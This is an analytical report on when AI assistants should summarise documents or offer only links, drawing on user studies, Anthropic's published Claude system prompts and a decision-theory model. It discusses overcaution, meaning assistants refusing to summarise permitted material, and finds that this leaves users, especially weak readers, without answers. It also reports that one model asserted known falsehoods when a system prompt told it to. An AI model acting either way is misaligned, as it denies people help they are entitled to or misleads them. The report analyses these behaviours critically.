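AI companies could pay the sources they use, through licences or direct funding. How much this would help depends on what a source gets from its visitors.

| Source | Who maintains it | What visits bring | Could payment replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fee page | Paid officials | Reports of errors | It hardly needs to |
| News site | Paid journalists | Advertising and subscriptions | Largely, if the payment is high enough |
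| Wikipedia | Volunteers | Donations and new volunteers | The donations, but not the volunteers |
| Stack Overflow | Its users | New questions and answers | Not directly |

The problem is small for the official sources in most of this report's examples. HM Passport Office has to publish its fees however few people read the page. Government sites also make up a larger share of the links in Google's AI summaries (6%) than in its ordinary results (2%), according to Pew Research Center.

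Wikipedia is less able to charge AI companies because its text is openly licensed, so they can reuse it without buying permission. The Wikimedia Foundation can still charge for fast, reliable bulk access. That money could cover servers, the growing cost of detecting bots, and staff to recruit and support editors, but paying people to write the articles would make Wikipedia a different kind of project.

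Money solves even less of the problem for Stack Overflow, because a licence fee goes to the company that owns the site, while unpaid programmers write the answers. The company could share the fee with them, but it would still need people to bring new problems to the site. An assistant could help by offering to post a question it couldn't answer. It could also report apparent errors to the owners of official pages, which would replace some of the corrections that readers used to send.

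## What do people lose when an assistant will not summarise?

If Air Canada's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt only the link to the bereavement policy, it couldn't have misstated the policy. Moffatt would still have had to open the page, find the rule on late requests and understand it. Giving only a link removes the risk of a bad summary but adds the risk that the user never gets an answer. Which risk is larger depends on why the assistant won't summarise and what the user does with the link.

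### Three reasons for giving only a link

An assistant may be unable to check the current version of a document because it has no search tool or the page won't load. If it then gives only a link, someone who wants the passport fee can easily find the right row in the GOV.UK table. But a tenant who asks whether their landlord can keep their deposit over a stained carpet has to find the relevant section of the tenancy law, check whether a later law has changed it and decide whether it covers the stain. The assistant could still explain how deposits generally work and point out what needs checking, because it only needs to leave out what may have changed.

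An assistant may also decline to summarise because the subject is medicine or law, even when the current text is in its context. Suppose someone has missed a morning tablet and asks whether to take it now. The leaflet may well contain the rule, such as to take the tablet unless the next dose is nearly due. If the assistant only gives a link, the person has to find that rule among pages of side effects and decide what "nearly due" means, perhaps while ill or in a hurry. Caution is a good reason not to choose a dose for someone, but a much weaker reason not to pass on what is in the leaflet.

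Copyright can also be an obstacle to summarising. For example, the required height of a handrail may be in a technical standard that its publisher sells. If the assistant only gives a link, the user has to buy the whole document for one number or do without it. Copyright generally protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it, so it is a strong reason not to reproduce pages of the standard but a weak reason to withhold the height, provided the assistant has lawful access to the document.

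### Reading a document or asking about it

An ideal experiment would give some people only a link and others a summary of the same page, then test both groups. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, came close to this with 1,463 Californian voters in October 2024. Each voter answered questions on one November ballot proposal, which was about the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could use the state's official voter guide, and the other half could use a chatbot that answered only from that guide. Each correct answer earned 20 cents. The answers to the basic questions were in the first page or two of the guide's text on the proposal, and the answers to the in-depth questions came later.

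| | Official guide | Chatbot using the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |

The chatbot cut the share of wrong answers to the in-depth questions from 24.3% to 10.6%, but made no real difference to the basic ones. People therefore lose little by being sent to a document if the answer is near the top, and more if they have to read on.

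In practice, an answer that only gave a link would probably do worse than the guide did here. Participants had the guide in the same window as the questions and earned money for using it well, whereas most people don't open an assistant's links. Of the voters who received the guide at home, only 54% usually or always read it, and 44% found it clear. However, the researchers worded the questions to make the answers hard to find with a text search, which favoured the chatbot.

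Ash and colleagues also report that chatbot users were about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong in-depth answer. The exact level is unclear, because the 24.8% they give for the guide group is higher than that group's share of wrong answers.

The chatbot had helped people find answers but hadn't helped them remember more. When 1,169 of the voters took another quiz about a week later, without the guide or the chatbot, the two groups did equally well.

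Other experiments compare ways of presenting a text. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) tested people's recall of facts about recycling and public transport 24 hours after they had read an essay, played a text-based game or talked to a chatbot. Average scores out of five were 2.07 for the essay, 2.60 for the game and 2.93 for the chatbot, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people took 12-point comprehension tests on plain-language summaries. They understood more when a model adapted the summary to them in conversation than when they read a longer one written by a person. Both versions were summaries, so the benefit over reading the original documents could be larger.

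### When the alternative is giving up

In an experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants answered questions whose answers were each in one of three YouTube videos. They could watch as much of the videos as they liked, or skip them. Without an assistant, they answered 17% of the questions without opening any video. With one, they answered only 5.5% without watching a video or asking the assistant.

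On questions about longer videos, people without an assistant were right 86% of the time if they had watched the relevant part and about 50% of the time if they had skipped it. With a correct assistant, people who skipped that part were right about 85% of the time. When the researchers made the assistant give false answers, that figure fell to about 20%.

These figures give a rough idea of what a summary is worth to two kinds of people.

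| Without an assistant, the person would have | Accuracy without an assistant | Relies on a correct assistant | Relies on a wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the relevant part | 86% | 85% | About 20% |
| Skipped it | 50% | 85% | About 20% |

For someone who would have watched the video, a correct summary saves time but doesn't improve accuracy, and a wrong one lowers it a great deal. If they would have skipped the video, a correct answer raises their accuracy by about 35 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 30, so an assistant helps on average even if it is right slightly less than half the time. The comparison is between different people, and those who skip a video when they have an assistant may not resemble those who skip it without one.

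An average also gives every mistake the same weight. If a wrong answer about a medicine could put someone in hospital, an assistant that is right half the time is far too unreliable, even for people who would never read the leaflet.

Some participants noticed something was wrong. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was truthful and 15.7% when it wasn't. With longer videos, the share rose only from 9.9% to 13.8%. People were apparently less willing to check when it took longer, as they would be with a long legal document.

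### What people learn from the sources themselves

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the main evidence against summaries, from seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of the experiments, people researched a practical subject and then wrote advice for a friend.

In the first study that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and more like other people's.

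Melumad and Yun found the same pattern in their second and third experiments. ChatGPT might have given people less varied information, so in the second experiment they showed 1,979 people the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary. In the third, everyone used Google to learn about a healthier lifestyle, but some saw ordinary results and others saw an AI Overview. Differences in the facts or in the company's product therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

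In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to the press release quoted in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025).

A summary that links to its sources can have the same drawback as one that doesn't. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, from Science News Explores, describes an experiment with about 800 people that included a version of ChatGPT with source links. Only about one in four of its users opened a link, and its users still came away with shallower knowledge than people who had used a web search.

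These experiments measured depth through people's own reports, the content of their advice and other people's ratings, not a test with right and wrong answers. The participants' pay also didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they may have had little reason to do more than copy the gist of a summary. Someone about to spend money on a garden might ask more questions. However, Hedrih notes that the results also held for subjects that mattered personally to the participants.

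In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI Overviews turned off. They then took a knowledge test with nine multiple-choice questions and four open-ended ones. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse, especially on questions that required critical thinking, such as judging the nutritional quality of two meal plans.

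One possible reason, based on the participants' diaries, is that ChatGPT tended to produce finished meal plans instead of explaining the principles behind them, and people let it choose much of the information. A ready-made plan helps with this week's dinners but gives people little practice in judging other people's plans.

*Althea* (2026) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. At a follow-up, people who had searched for evidence themselves judged 77.1% of claims correctly, compared with 57.5% for those who had used a chatbot that gave summaries and 49.3% for a control group. But only 45.8% of those who had searched for themselves returned for the follow-up, compared with 70.6% of the summary users, and those who returned may have been the most motivated.

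Dropout may not explain the whole gap. If everyone who dropped out had scored 49.3%, like the control group, the self-searchers would have averaged about 62% and the summary users about 55%. The low return rate may also be a sign of how demanding unaided searching is.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 104 people solved five reading-comprehension problems with GPT-5 available and then three without it. Another 97 solved all eight alone. The results supported the study's earlier finding, from fraction problems, that people do worse on their own after working with AI. Someone who has to read many similar documents, such as a new benefits adviser, may gain from struggling through the first few without a summary.

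### Do the findings conflict?

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues had 1,147 people in Britain research two issues, such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and the searchers about 20.

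The title slightly overstates the findings. On the researchers' scale, the benefit of researching an issue was 0.26. They estimated the difference between the two tools at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends well beyond the 0.05 either side of zero that they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Search could be better by about a third of the total benefit, or the chatbot by about half.

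In a separate study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with instructions to argue for one side or to support the user's existing views. Neither instruction made a clear difference to which statements people believed. This is compatible with the great damage that false answers did in the video experiment, because the assistant there had instructions to give wrong answers, while an assistant can argue for one side using true facts.

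Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, report similar results from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those who used Google. Participants who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than Google users did.

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, also found no clear difference. They asked 194 people to list arguments on a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, before and after using a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and searchers 2.58. Chatbot users scored 2.82 out of 4 for reasoning and searchers 2.85. The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could easily have missed a small one.

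| Study | What participants had to do | What the comparison group did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | Find details of a proposal | Read the official guide | Chatbot better, but no difference a week later |
| Møller and colleagues | Find details in videos | Watched or skipped the videos | Assistant better when correct, much worse when wrong |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Judge statements about political issues | Searched the web | No clear difference |
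| Yu and colleagues | List arguments and explain a view | Searched the web | No clear difference |
| Melumad and Yun | Give a friend practical advice | Read web pages | Web pages better |
| Mittal and colleagues | Apply knowledge built up over eight days | Searched Google every day | Google better |

Differences in the task explain most of the disagreement. Summaries did best when people needed a single detail and worst when they had to build up knowledge and use it. Melumad makes the same distinction in an article republished by ScienceAlert, where she recommends AI for quick factual answers but not for developing deep knowledge of a subject.

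The task doesn't explain everything, because participants in the study by Yu and colleagues also had to do more than find one fact. Their topics were familiar, so many of them probably knew the main arguments already and had little to learn from either tool. A beginner learning to plant a garden has more to gain from seeing how several sources fit together.

People in most of these studies had to use a source or were paid to, so the results show what happens when someone without a summary reads something else. Reading may well teach a user more than a summary would, but the results offer little evidence about users who see a link and give up.

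Following a link to one maintained source is also different from searching through many websites. Melumad and Yun attribute the deeper learning to the work of finding and combining different sources. Looking up a passport fee in the GOV.UK table doesn't involve that work, so refusing to state the fee won't help anyone learn more about passports.

Some people lose little without a summary because they want the document itself. A researcher looking for papers to read, for example, will open some of them anyway. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used a search engine for social science research with and without AI summaries of the top five results. Their satisfaction and confidence tended to be higher with the summaries, but not significantly, and they rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full.

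### Who bears the cost of refusal?

People with less education or background knowledge seem likely to benefit most from a summary, and there is some support for this. Ash and colleagues asked the Californian voters how much they would need to be paid to answer one more question. Those without a college degree asked for an average of about 45 cents with the guide and 33 cents with the chatbot. People who knew little about the proposal also asked for about 6 cents less with the chatbot. The chatbot made no clear difference for college graduates or people who already knew about the proposal.

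This held only for voters who had just seen their score on the first quiz, and only 123 of those had no degree. People who hadn't seen their score asked for about the same amount with either tool. The result is therefore only weak evidence that less educated users lose more from a refusal.

Other studies have mixed results. In *ReLay*, neither education nor health literacy predicted how much a person gained from the adapted summaries, though 50 people are too few to rule out a difference. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that gives voting advice, and participants appreciated that it helped with difficult terms and missing background knowledge. But daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge, compared with people who rarely or never used one. People who struggle with official documents and have little practice with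 chatbots may therefore benefit less than hoped.

Beginners can also learn less from an assistant, even when it makes the work easier. *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* describes a study in which students who knew little about a subject learned less with language models than students who knew a lot. A summary can help a beginner with today's form without preparing them for the next one.

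The people who stand to lose the most are largely missing from these trials. About 80% of the Californian voters had a college education, as did 87% of Yu and colleagues' participants, who also had to have English as their primary language. Møller and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers. Such participants can usually read the source if they have to, so the trials probably understate how much someone who reads poorly or is working in a second language loses when an assistant refuses to summarise.

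A reader who struggles with English is more likely to get no answer at all from a link to a long English document. A summary in simpler words, or in their own language, could be the only version they can use. They are also less able to check the summary against the original, so if it omits a condition, it could harm them more than it would a fluent reader.

Refusals can affect a lot of ordinary paperwork. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified conversations about political subjects, including taxes, courts and state services. On these subjects, 89.5% of users' messages involved seeking information, writing or working with documents, and a substantial share involved the kind of paperwork that public programmes often require. If the assistant offers only a link, someone who turned to it because they couldn't afford an accountant or a lawyer has to manage with the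 document alone.

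## What do developers tell their assistants to do?

Developers influence whether an assistant summarises a document, links to it or answers from memory. They do this partly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including many earlier versions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab to do this for its chat products.

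The published prompts cover only some uses of Claude. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other versions. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. The app prompts also don't apply to products that other businesses build on Claude. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, would need its own rule about medicines.

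### What Claude does without a search tool

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains three dated versions of one model's prompt. Some of the page titles are in other languages, but the prompts are in English. In the version of 9 November 2026, Anthropic gives Claude different instructions for different kinds of question. The table shows what Claude should do when it can't search.

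| What the user asks or claims | What Claude should do | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child | Give no number and refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor | Referral to a source |
| Who holds a public office | Give the name it remembers, warn that it may be outdated and suggest a web search | Memory with a warning |
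| What Claude costs, or how many messages a user can send | Say that it doesn't know and give the address of Anthropic's support site | Link-only |
| A legal or financial question | Give the facts the person needs to decide, and note that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser | Information with a disclaimer |
| A claim about something after the training cutoff | Neither confirm nor deny it | Abstaining |

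For everything else that may have changed, a broader instruction applies: Claude should acknowledge that newer information could supersede what it knows and suggest a web search. According to the prompt, Opus 4.7's knowledge is reliable up to the end of January 2026, and the British passport fee rose in April. If a user asked for the online fee, Opus 4.7 would therefore probably answer £94.50 and warn that this may be out of date. If the user replied that the fee was now £102, Claude should neither accept nor reject the new figure. This guards against the tendency to adopt whatever a user claims in a single sentence, but it also leaves a user who has the right figure without confirmation.

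This instruction applies whenever a fact could have changed, so it covers outdated answers even when the model is confident in them. Another line in the prompt does depend on confidence, because it tells Claude to admit when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true.

The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) goes further. Claude should tell the user when it gives a web address, name or specific figure that it can't verify. If it has no real basis for an answer, it should admit that it doesn't know. With search off, Claude would have to flag a remembered passport fee and a remembered link to the fee page. It wouldn't need to flag the support address, because Anthropic supplies that in the prompt.

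Anthropic could supply its prices in the same way, but it would have to edit every model's prompt whenever a price changed. A link avoids this work, but the user has to look up the price.

### The children's dosing rule

The rule for children's medicine is the most detailed instruction about sources in the Opus 4.7 prompt. It works as follows.

1. Claude applies the rule only if the user explicitly says that the medicine is for a child and isn't a healthcare professional asking for work.
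2. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. If a doctor prescribed the medicine, Claude defers to the dose on the prescription label and suggests a pharmacist for questions.
3. For an over-the-counter medicine, Claude searches for the product's label and checks it against an official copy of the same label.
4. Claude reports the dose for the child's age and weight, along with any instruction to ask a doctor. If the label gives no dose for that child or advises against the product, Claude passes that on and refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist.
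5. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, it gives no number from memory.

Anthropic gives this rule because the dose depends on the child's weight and the specific product, and a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. Checking a second copy of the label reduces the risk of using an old page or the label for a different strength of the same medicine. The rule mentions DailyMed as one place to find an official copy. *Labeling for CBER-Regulated Products*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes DailyMed as the official provider of FDA label information. DailyMed covers medicines sold in the United States, so a parent in Britain would need another source.

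When Claude can search, the rule calls for it to paraphrase the label and repeat any instruction to ask a doctor, so that it doesn't drop a condition. *Choosing Over the Counter Medicines for Your Child*, from HealthyChildren.org, similarly tells parents to check that the product is safe for the child's age and to work out the dose by weight. If they don't know the weight, they can use the label's dose for the child's age.

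In chats that use this published prompt with search turned off, Claude will normally have to withhold the number. This is a minor problem for a parent who has the bottle in front of them, since the dosing chart is usually on the label or the box. It is more serious if they threw the box away and the label is too worn to read.

The rule's wording leaves some gaps. It applies only if the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child. Someone might instead ask how much children's pain reliever to give for a weight of 10 kilograms, and the rule wouldn't apply even though Claude could easily infer that the patient is a child. The prompt also has no equivalent rule for adults, so an adult who asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller may get a figure from memory, subject only to the general instructions on uncertainty and outdated knowledge.

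### When did the dosing rule appear?

Anthropic dates the versions of its system prompts, which helps narrow down when it added the rule. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers a newer model, and its *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) covers an older one.

| Date of version (2026) | Model | Children's dosing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | No |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | No |
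| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | No |
| 30 October | Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Yes |
| 9 November | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Yes |

Anthropic added the rule to Opus 5's published prompt between 24 July and 30 October. Fable 5.1's prompt did not include it on 1 September, which suggests that Anthropic wrote it in September or October, unless the company treated that model differently. The wording is identical for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so it looks like a general policy rather than a correction for one model's mistakes.

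Anthropic also revises the prompts of older models. Its *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes a version from 9 November 2026 for a model released in October 2025. A model's instructions may change several times in a year while its weights stay the same.

### Who should do the looking up?

Other instructions favour giving an answer over sending the user away. Opus 4.7's April prompt told Claude to use an available tool to find missing information before asking the user for it, and to search again if the first results were irrelevant. Opus 4.6's November prompt still tells Claude to call a tool instead of asking the user to do the lookup. The November prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 also make helping the default and let Claude decline only when there is a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. The dosing rule is compatible with these instructions because it tells Claude to find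 and report the dose when it can.

Some referrals are meant to limit harm. If someone asks Claude Fable 5.1 about illegal drugs, it should explain dangerous interactions and the signs of an overdose but give no specific instructions on doses or combinations. It can refer the person to harm-reduction websites instead. This resembles a split answer, but Anthropic divides the information by how much harm it could do rather than how quickly it changes.

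Copyright limits quotation in a similar way. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 not to reproduce passages from books and articles, even in part, but to describe or analyze them instead. Read strictly, this rule stops the model from quoting the sentence in a news article that supports its answer, although a short quotation is often the easiest part of an answer to check. The rule doesn't mention statutes, medicine labels or official fee tables.

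### What Claude tells voters

Opus 5's instructions on voting changed during the American midterm elections. The 30 October version told Claude not to answer a voting question by naming the candidate, party or position associated with a characteristic of the user. Claude was instead to give useful information and direct the person to "better resources", which the prompt didn't specify.

The version of 9 November, six days after election day, is much more detailed. When someone wants help deciding how to vote, Claude should organise each race or ballot measure around that person's priorities. It should show where each option fits those priorities and report the positions of groups and writers the person trusts. It can name a candidate who matches the person's views, but it shouldn't recommend a party or fill out the ballot.

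These instructions are about choosing candidates and policies. Polling places, registration deadlines and identification rules vary by state and can change between elections, but the prompt covers them only through its general instruction about outdated knowledge. It gives exact web addresses for questions about Claude but doesn't name an official election website. Opus 5's reliable cutoff is the end of May 2026, so without search it may also not know who was on the November ballot. The Californian chatbot that answered only from the state's voter guide had a much firmer basis for answering such questions.

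Anthropic tested its models on a new set of longer conversations about election integrity and found fewer failed and borderline responses from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8. This is some evidence that Opus 5 handles elections better in general, but it doesn't measure how often Claude sends voters to the right official page.

### Instructions also go out of date

A developer can correct a model's outdated memory by putting a newer fact in the system prompt. But that fact can also go out of date, and the model is likely to still rely on it.

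Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) shows a change in what Claude is told about Anthropic's products. The prompt of 24 November 2025 listed several ways to use Claude and added, "There are no other Anthropic products." The version of 18 January 2026 added Cowork to the list and removed that sentence, which would have led Claude to deny that a new product existed. The replacement is a warning that details "may have changed since this prompt was last edited", which gives Claude a reason to be careful.

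Claims about which model is best can go out of date faster. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) called Opus 4.8 the most advanced publicly available model on 28 May 2026, twelve days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Opus 4.7's prompt made a similar claim about that model in April, but by 30 October it described the model as "from an earlier generation".

Even a regularly revised prompt can contain outdated statements. When Anthropic's safeguards redirect a question from Fable to Opus 5, the user may be confused, so Opus 5's prompt includes a note to help Claude explain what happened. The note described the situation as "very recent!" in July and still did in November. It also quotes a description of Opus 5 as the company's "next-most-capable model", which is probably no longer true, since the same prompt now lists Opus 5.5.

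Outdated information about a helpline could do harm. Anthropic tells Claude to suggest the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), because NEDA's helpline has been permanently disconnected. A model trained on old pages may well need this correction. The instruction appears in Opus 4.7's April 2026 prompt but not in Opus 4.5's from January.

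The correction names the organisation but gives no phone number. With search off, Claude has to recall the number from training or leave the user to find it. The instruction also has no date or link. If the Alliance's helpline closed too, Claude would keep recommending it until Anthropic edited the prompt.

Opus 5's notice about export controls is a better model for such corrections. It says that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that access returned on 1 July after the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The notice links to Anthropic's statement and tells Claude that this notice is its only source of knowledge about these events. It also warns that more may have happened since, and tells Claude to check if it can search. Willison quoted the notice on his blog in August, and the November prompt still includes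 it.

Without the notice, Opus 5 would have no information about the suspension and might deny that it happened. Fable 5.1's reliable cutoff is the end of June, so its training data may cover the suspension but not the return of access the next day. Its September prompt has no such notice, only the general warning about outdated knowledge.

Opus 4.6's prompt still includes a note that Donald Trump won the 2024 election and is the current president. The model's reliable cutoff is May 2025, six months after the election, so its training data should already include the result. Anthropic may not have trusted the model to recall it, or may have carried the note over from an older model's prompt. The note gives the date of the inauguration but not the end of the term, 20 January 2029, which the model could use to determine when the note expires.

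The documentation pages date each version of a prompt, but the text that Claude receives doesn't include that date. Claude gets today's date but can't tell how long ago Anthropic last edited the instructions. A "last edited" line at the top would fix this.

### Do models follow these instructions?

Anthropic's tests suggest that system prompts change Claude's behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the app's prompt than with no system prompt. In separate tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than earlier models', and child safety needed improvement. Anthropic reports that changes to the app's prompt largely fixed these problems. Both results come from the company that wrote the prompts, and they concern harmful requests, not how Claude uses sources.

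In the experiments on searching and outdated documents, telling models they could abstain worked fairly well, but telling them to prefer the newest information didn't solve the problem. The dosing rule requires more than either instruction, because Claude has to notice that the rule applies, find the right product and confirm the label before it gives a number.

Obedience is also a problem when the instructions are wrong. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it was more likely to follow a system prompt instruction to assert something it knew to be false. An outdated instruction is harder to resist because the model may have no information that contradicts it.

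Anyone with access to Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's API, which accepts any system prompt, could test the dosing rule. They could ask Claude the same questions from parents once with the full November prompt and once with only the dosing rule removed. With search off, they would count how often Claude gave a number from memory. With search on, they would check each dose, and any instruction to ask a doctor, against the product's label.

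## How can the right response be worked out for a given question?

Anthropic's dosing rule fixes in advance what Claude should do with one kind of question, but a developer can't write such a rule for every question. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers a general method. A response's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The best response is the one with the highest expected value.

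### What each response is worth

The comparison uses seven quantities.

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Value to the user of a right answer |
| H | Harm to the user of a wrong answer |
| p | Chance that the model's memory is right today |
| q | Chance that a looked-up answer is right |
| k | Cost of looking it up, in time and money |
| u | Chance that the user opens a link |
| g | Chance that a user who opens the link reads the page correctly |

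V, H and k must be in the same unit. The simplest choice is to set V at 1, so that an H of 3 means a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. An answer from memory benefits the user by V with probability p and harms them by H with probability 1 − p. The other responses can be valued in the same way, with abstaining set at zero.

| Response | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | pV − (1 − p)H |
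| Quotation or cited paraphrase | qV − (1 − q)H − k |
| Link-only answer | u(gV − (1 − g)H) |
| Abstaining | 0 |

The chance q depends on every step of the lookup. If a search finds the current page 97% of the time and the assistant then restates it correctly 98% of the time, q is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95.

Subtracting the first value from the second shows that looking up beats memory when

(q − p)(V + H) > k

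Each time a lookup replaces a wrong answer with a right one, the user gains V and avoids H. Higher stakes therefore justify a more expensive search, but only if q is greater than p. If the pages a search finds are less reliable than the model's memory, higher stakes make searching a worse choice. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that use image-reading tools, credits Howard's 1966 work with the general principle that outside evidence is worth seeking only when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

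Memory beats abstaining when pV is greater than (1 − p)H, which simplifies to

p > H/(V + H)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, memory has to be right more than half the time to do more good than harm. If the harm is three times the good, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) traces this kind of threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow.

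*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold, t, in test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. (For a t of 0.75, the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores at least as well as abstaining.

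A link has positive value only if g exceeds the same threshold, H/(V + H). Below that threshold, readers misread the page so often that the link does more harm than good, and the net harm grows with the number of readers who open the link.

### Three cases

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and V is 1 throughout. The last four rows follow from the formulas.

| | Boiling point of water | Visa fee | Child's medicine dose, no search |
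|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| p | 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| q | 0.995 | 0.95 | None |
| k | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |
| u | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| g | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| **Memory** | **1.00** | −1.68 | −4.05 |
| **Looking up** | 0.94 | **0.75** | Unavailable |
| **Link only** | 0.05 | 0.36 | **0.40** |
| **Abstaining** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering from memory is better for the boiling point because a search has almost nothing to correct and may turn up a bad page. If the question is about an obscure solvent and p is only 0.7, answering from memory is worth 0.40, while looking up the answer is still worth 0.94. With these values, looking it up is better whenever p is below 0.97.

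In the visa fee example, the user is about to pay, and a wrong amount would delay their application. The ageing formula calculates p from a 90% chance that the model learned the right fee, information that is a year old, and fees that change about once a year. Looking up the fee is by far the best option. If the assistant has no search tool, giving a link is next best. The link is worth 0.36 only because an applicant has a strong reason to open it. At the 1% click rate that Pew Research Center recorded for Google's AI summaries, it would be worth 0.006, hardly more than abstaining.

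Suppose instead that the person is working out a rough budget for next year, so H falls to 0.2. Answering from memory is then worth 0.20, which is better than abstaining even though the figure is probably wrong. If the assistant can't search, the choice between memory and a link depends on u. If u stays at 0.6, the link is worth 0.53 and is the better choice. If the person has little reason to check and u falls to 0.05, the link is worth 0.04, and a remembered fee with a warning is better. For the applicant, the link is better than memory however small u is, because a remembered fee does more harm than saying nothing.

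In the medicine case, the "link" is a referral to the dosing chart on the label. Memory is right 95% of the time, which is below the 99% threshold set by an H of 100, so the assistant should refer the user to the chart. If search becomes available and checking the label gives a q of 0.998, looking up is worth 0.75 and the assistant should report the dose. Anthropic's dosing rule also switches from referring to reporting when search is available.

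If the label is worn or the parent reads English poorly, g might fall from 0.995 to 0.98. The referral would then be worth −0.82, and the assistant should send the parent to a pharmacist instead.

The zero for abstaining also assumes that a parent without an answer waits or asks someone. Suppose instead that every parent who doesn't consult the label guesses, and that guesses are right 80% of the time. A guess is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 100, or −19.2. With a u of 0.8, the referral comes to

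0.8 × 0.495 + 0.2 × (−19.2) = −3.4

which is only slightly better than −4.05 for the remembered dose. If 70% of parents consulted the label instead of 80%, the referral would come to −5.4, and withholding the number would do more harm than giving it. An assistant that withholds a dose therefore has to tell the parent not to guess and make it easy to reach the label or a pharmacist.

### Splitting the answer

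Many questions have one part whose answer rarely changes and another whose answer often does. A traveller who asks about a visa fee may also need to know what the fee depends on, such as the length of the stay. The assistant can choose the best response for each part separately.

Suppose the explanation of how the fee works has a V of 0.5 and an H of 0.5, and the model's memory of it is right 97% of the time. The values for the amount, and for u and g, are the same as for the applicant above. The assistant can't search.

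| Part of the answer | From memory | By link |
|---|---|---|
| How the fee works | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| The current amount | −1.68 | 0.36 |
| Both parts together | −1.21 | 0.60 |

A split answer explains from memory and gives the link for the amount, so it is worth 0.47 + 0.36 = 0.83, more than answering entirely from memory or giving only the link. If the assistant could search, it should still explain from memory but look up the amount, for a total of 1.22.

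To write a split answer, an assistant can go through four steps.

1. Break the draft answer into single claims.
2. For each claim, work out who could change it and how often they do.
3. State from memory the claims that are likely enough to be right, given the harm of a mistake.
4. Look up the rest. If that isn't possible, link to the maintained source and describe what to look for there.

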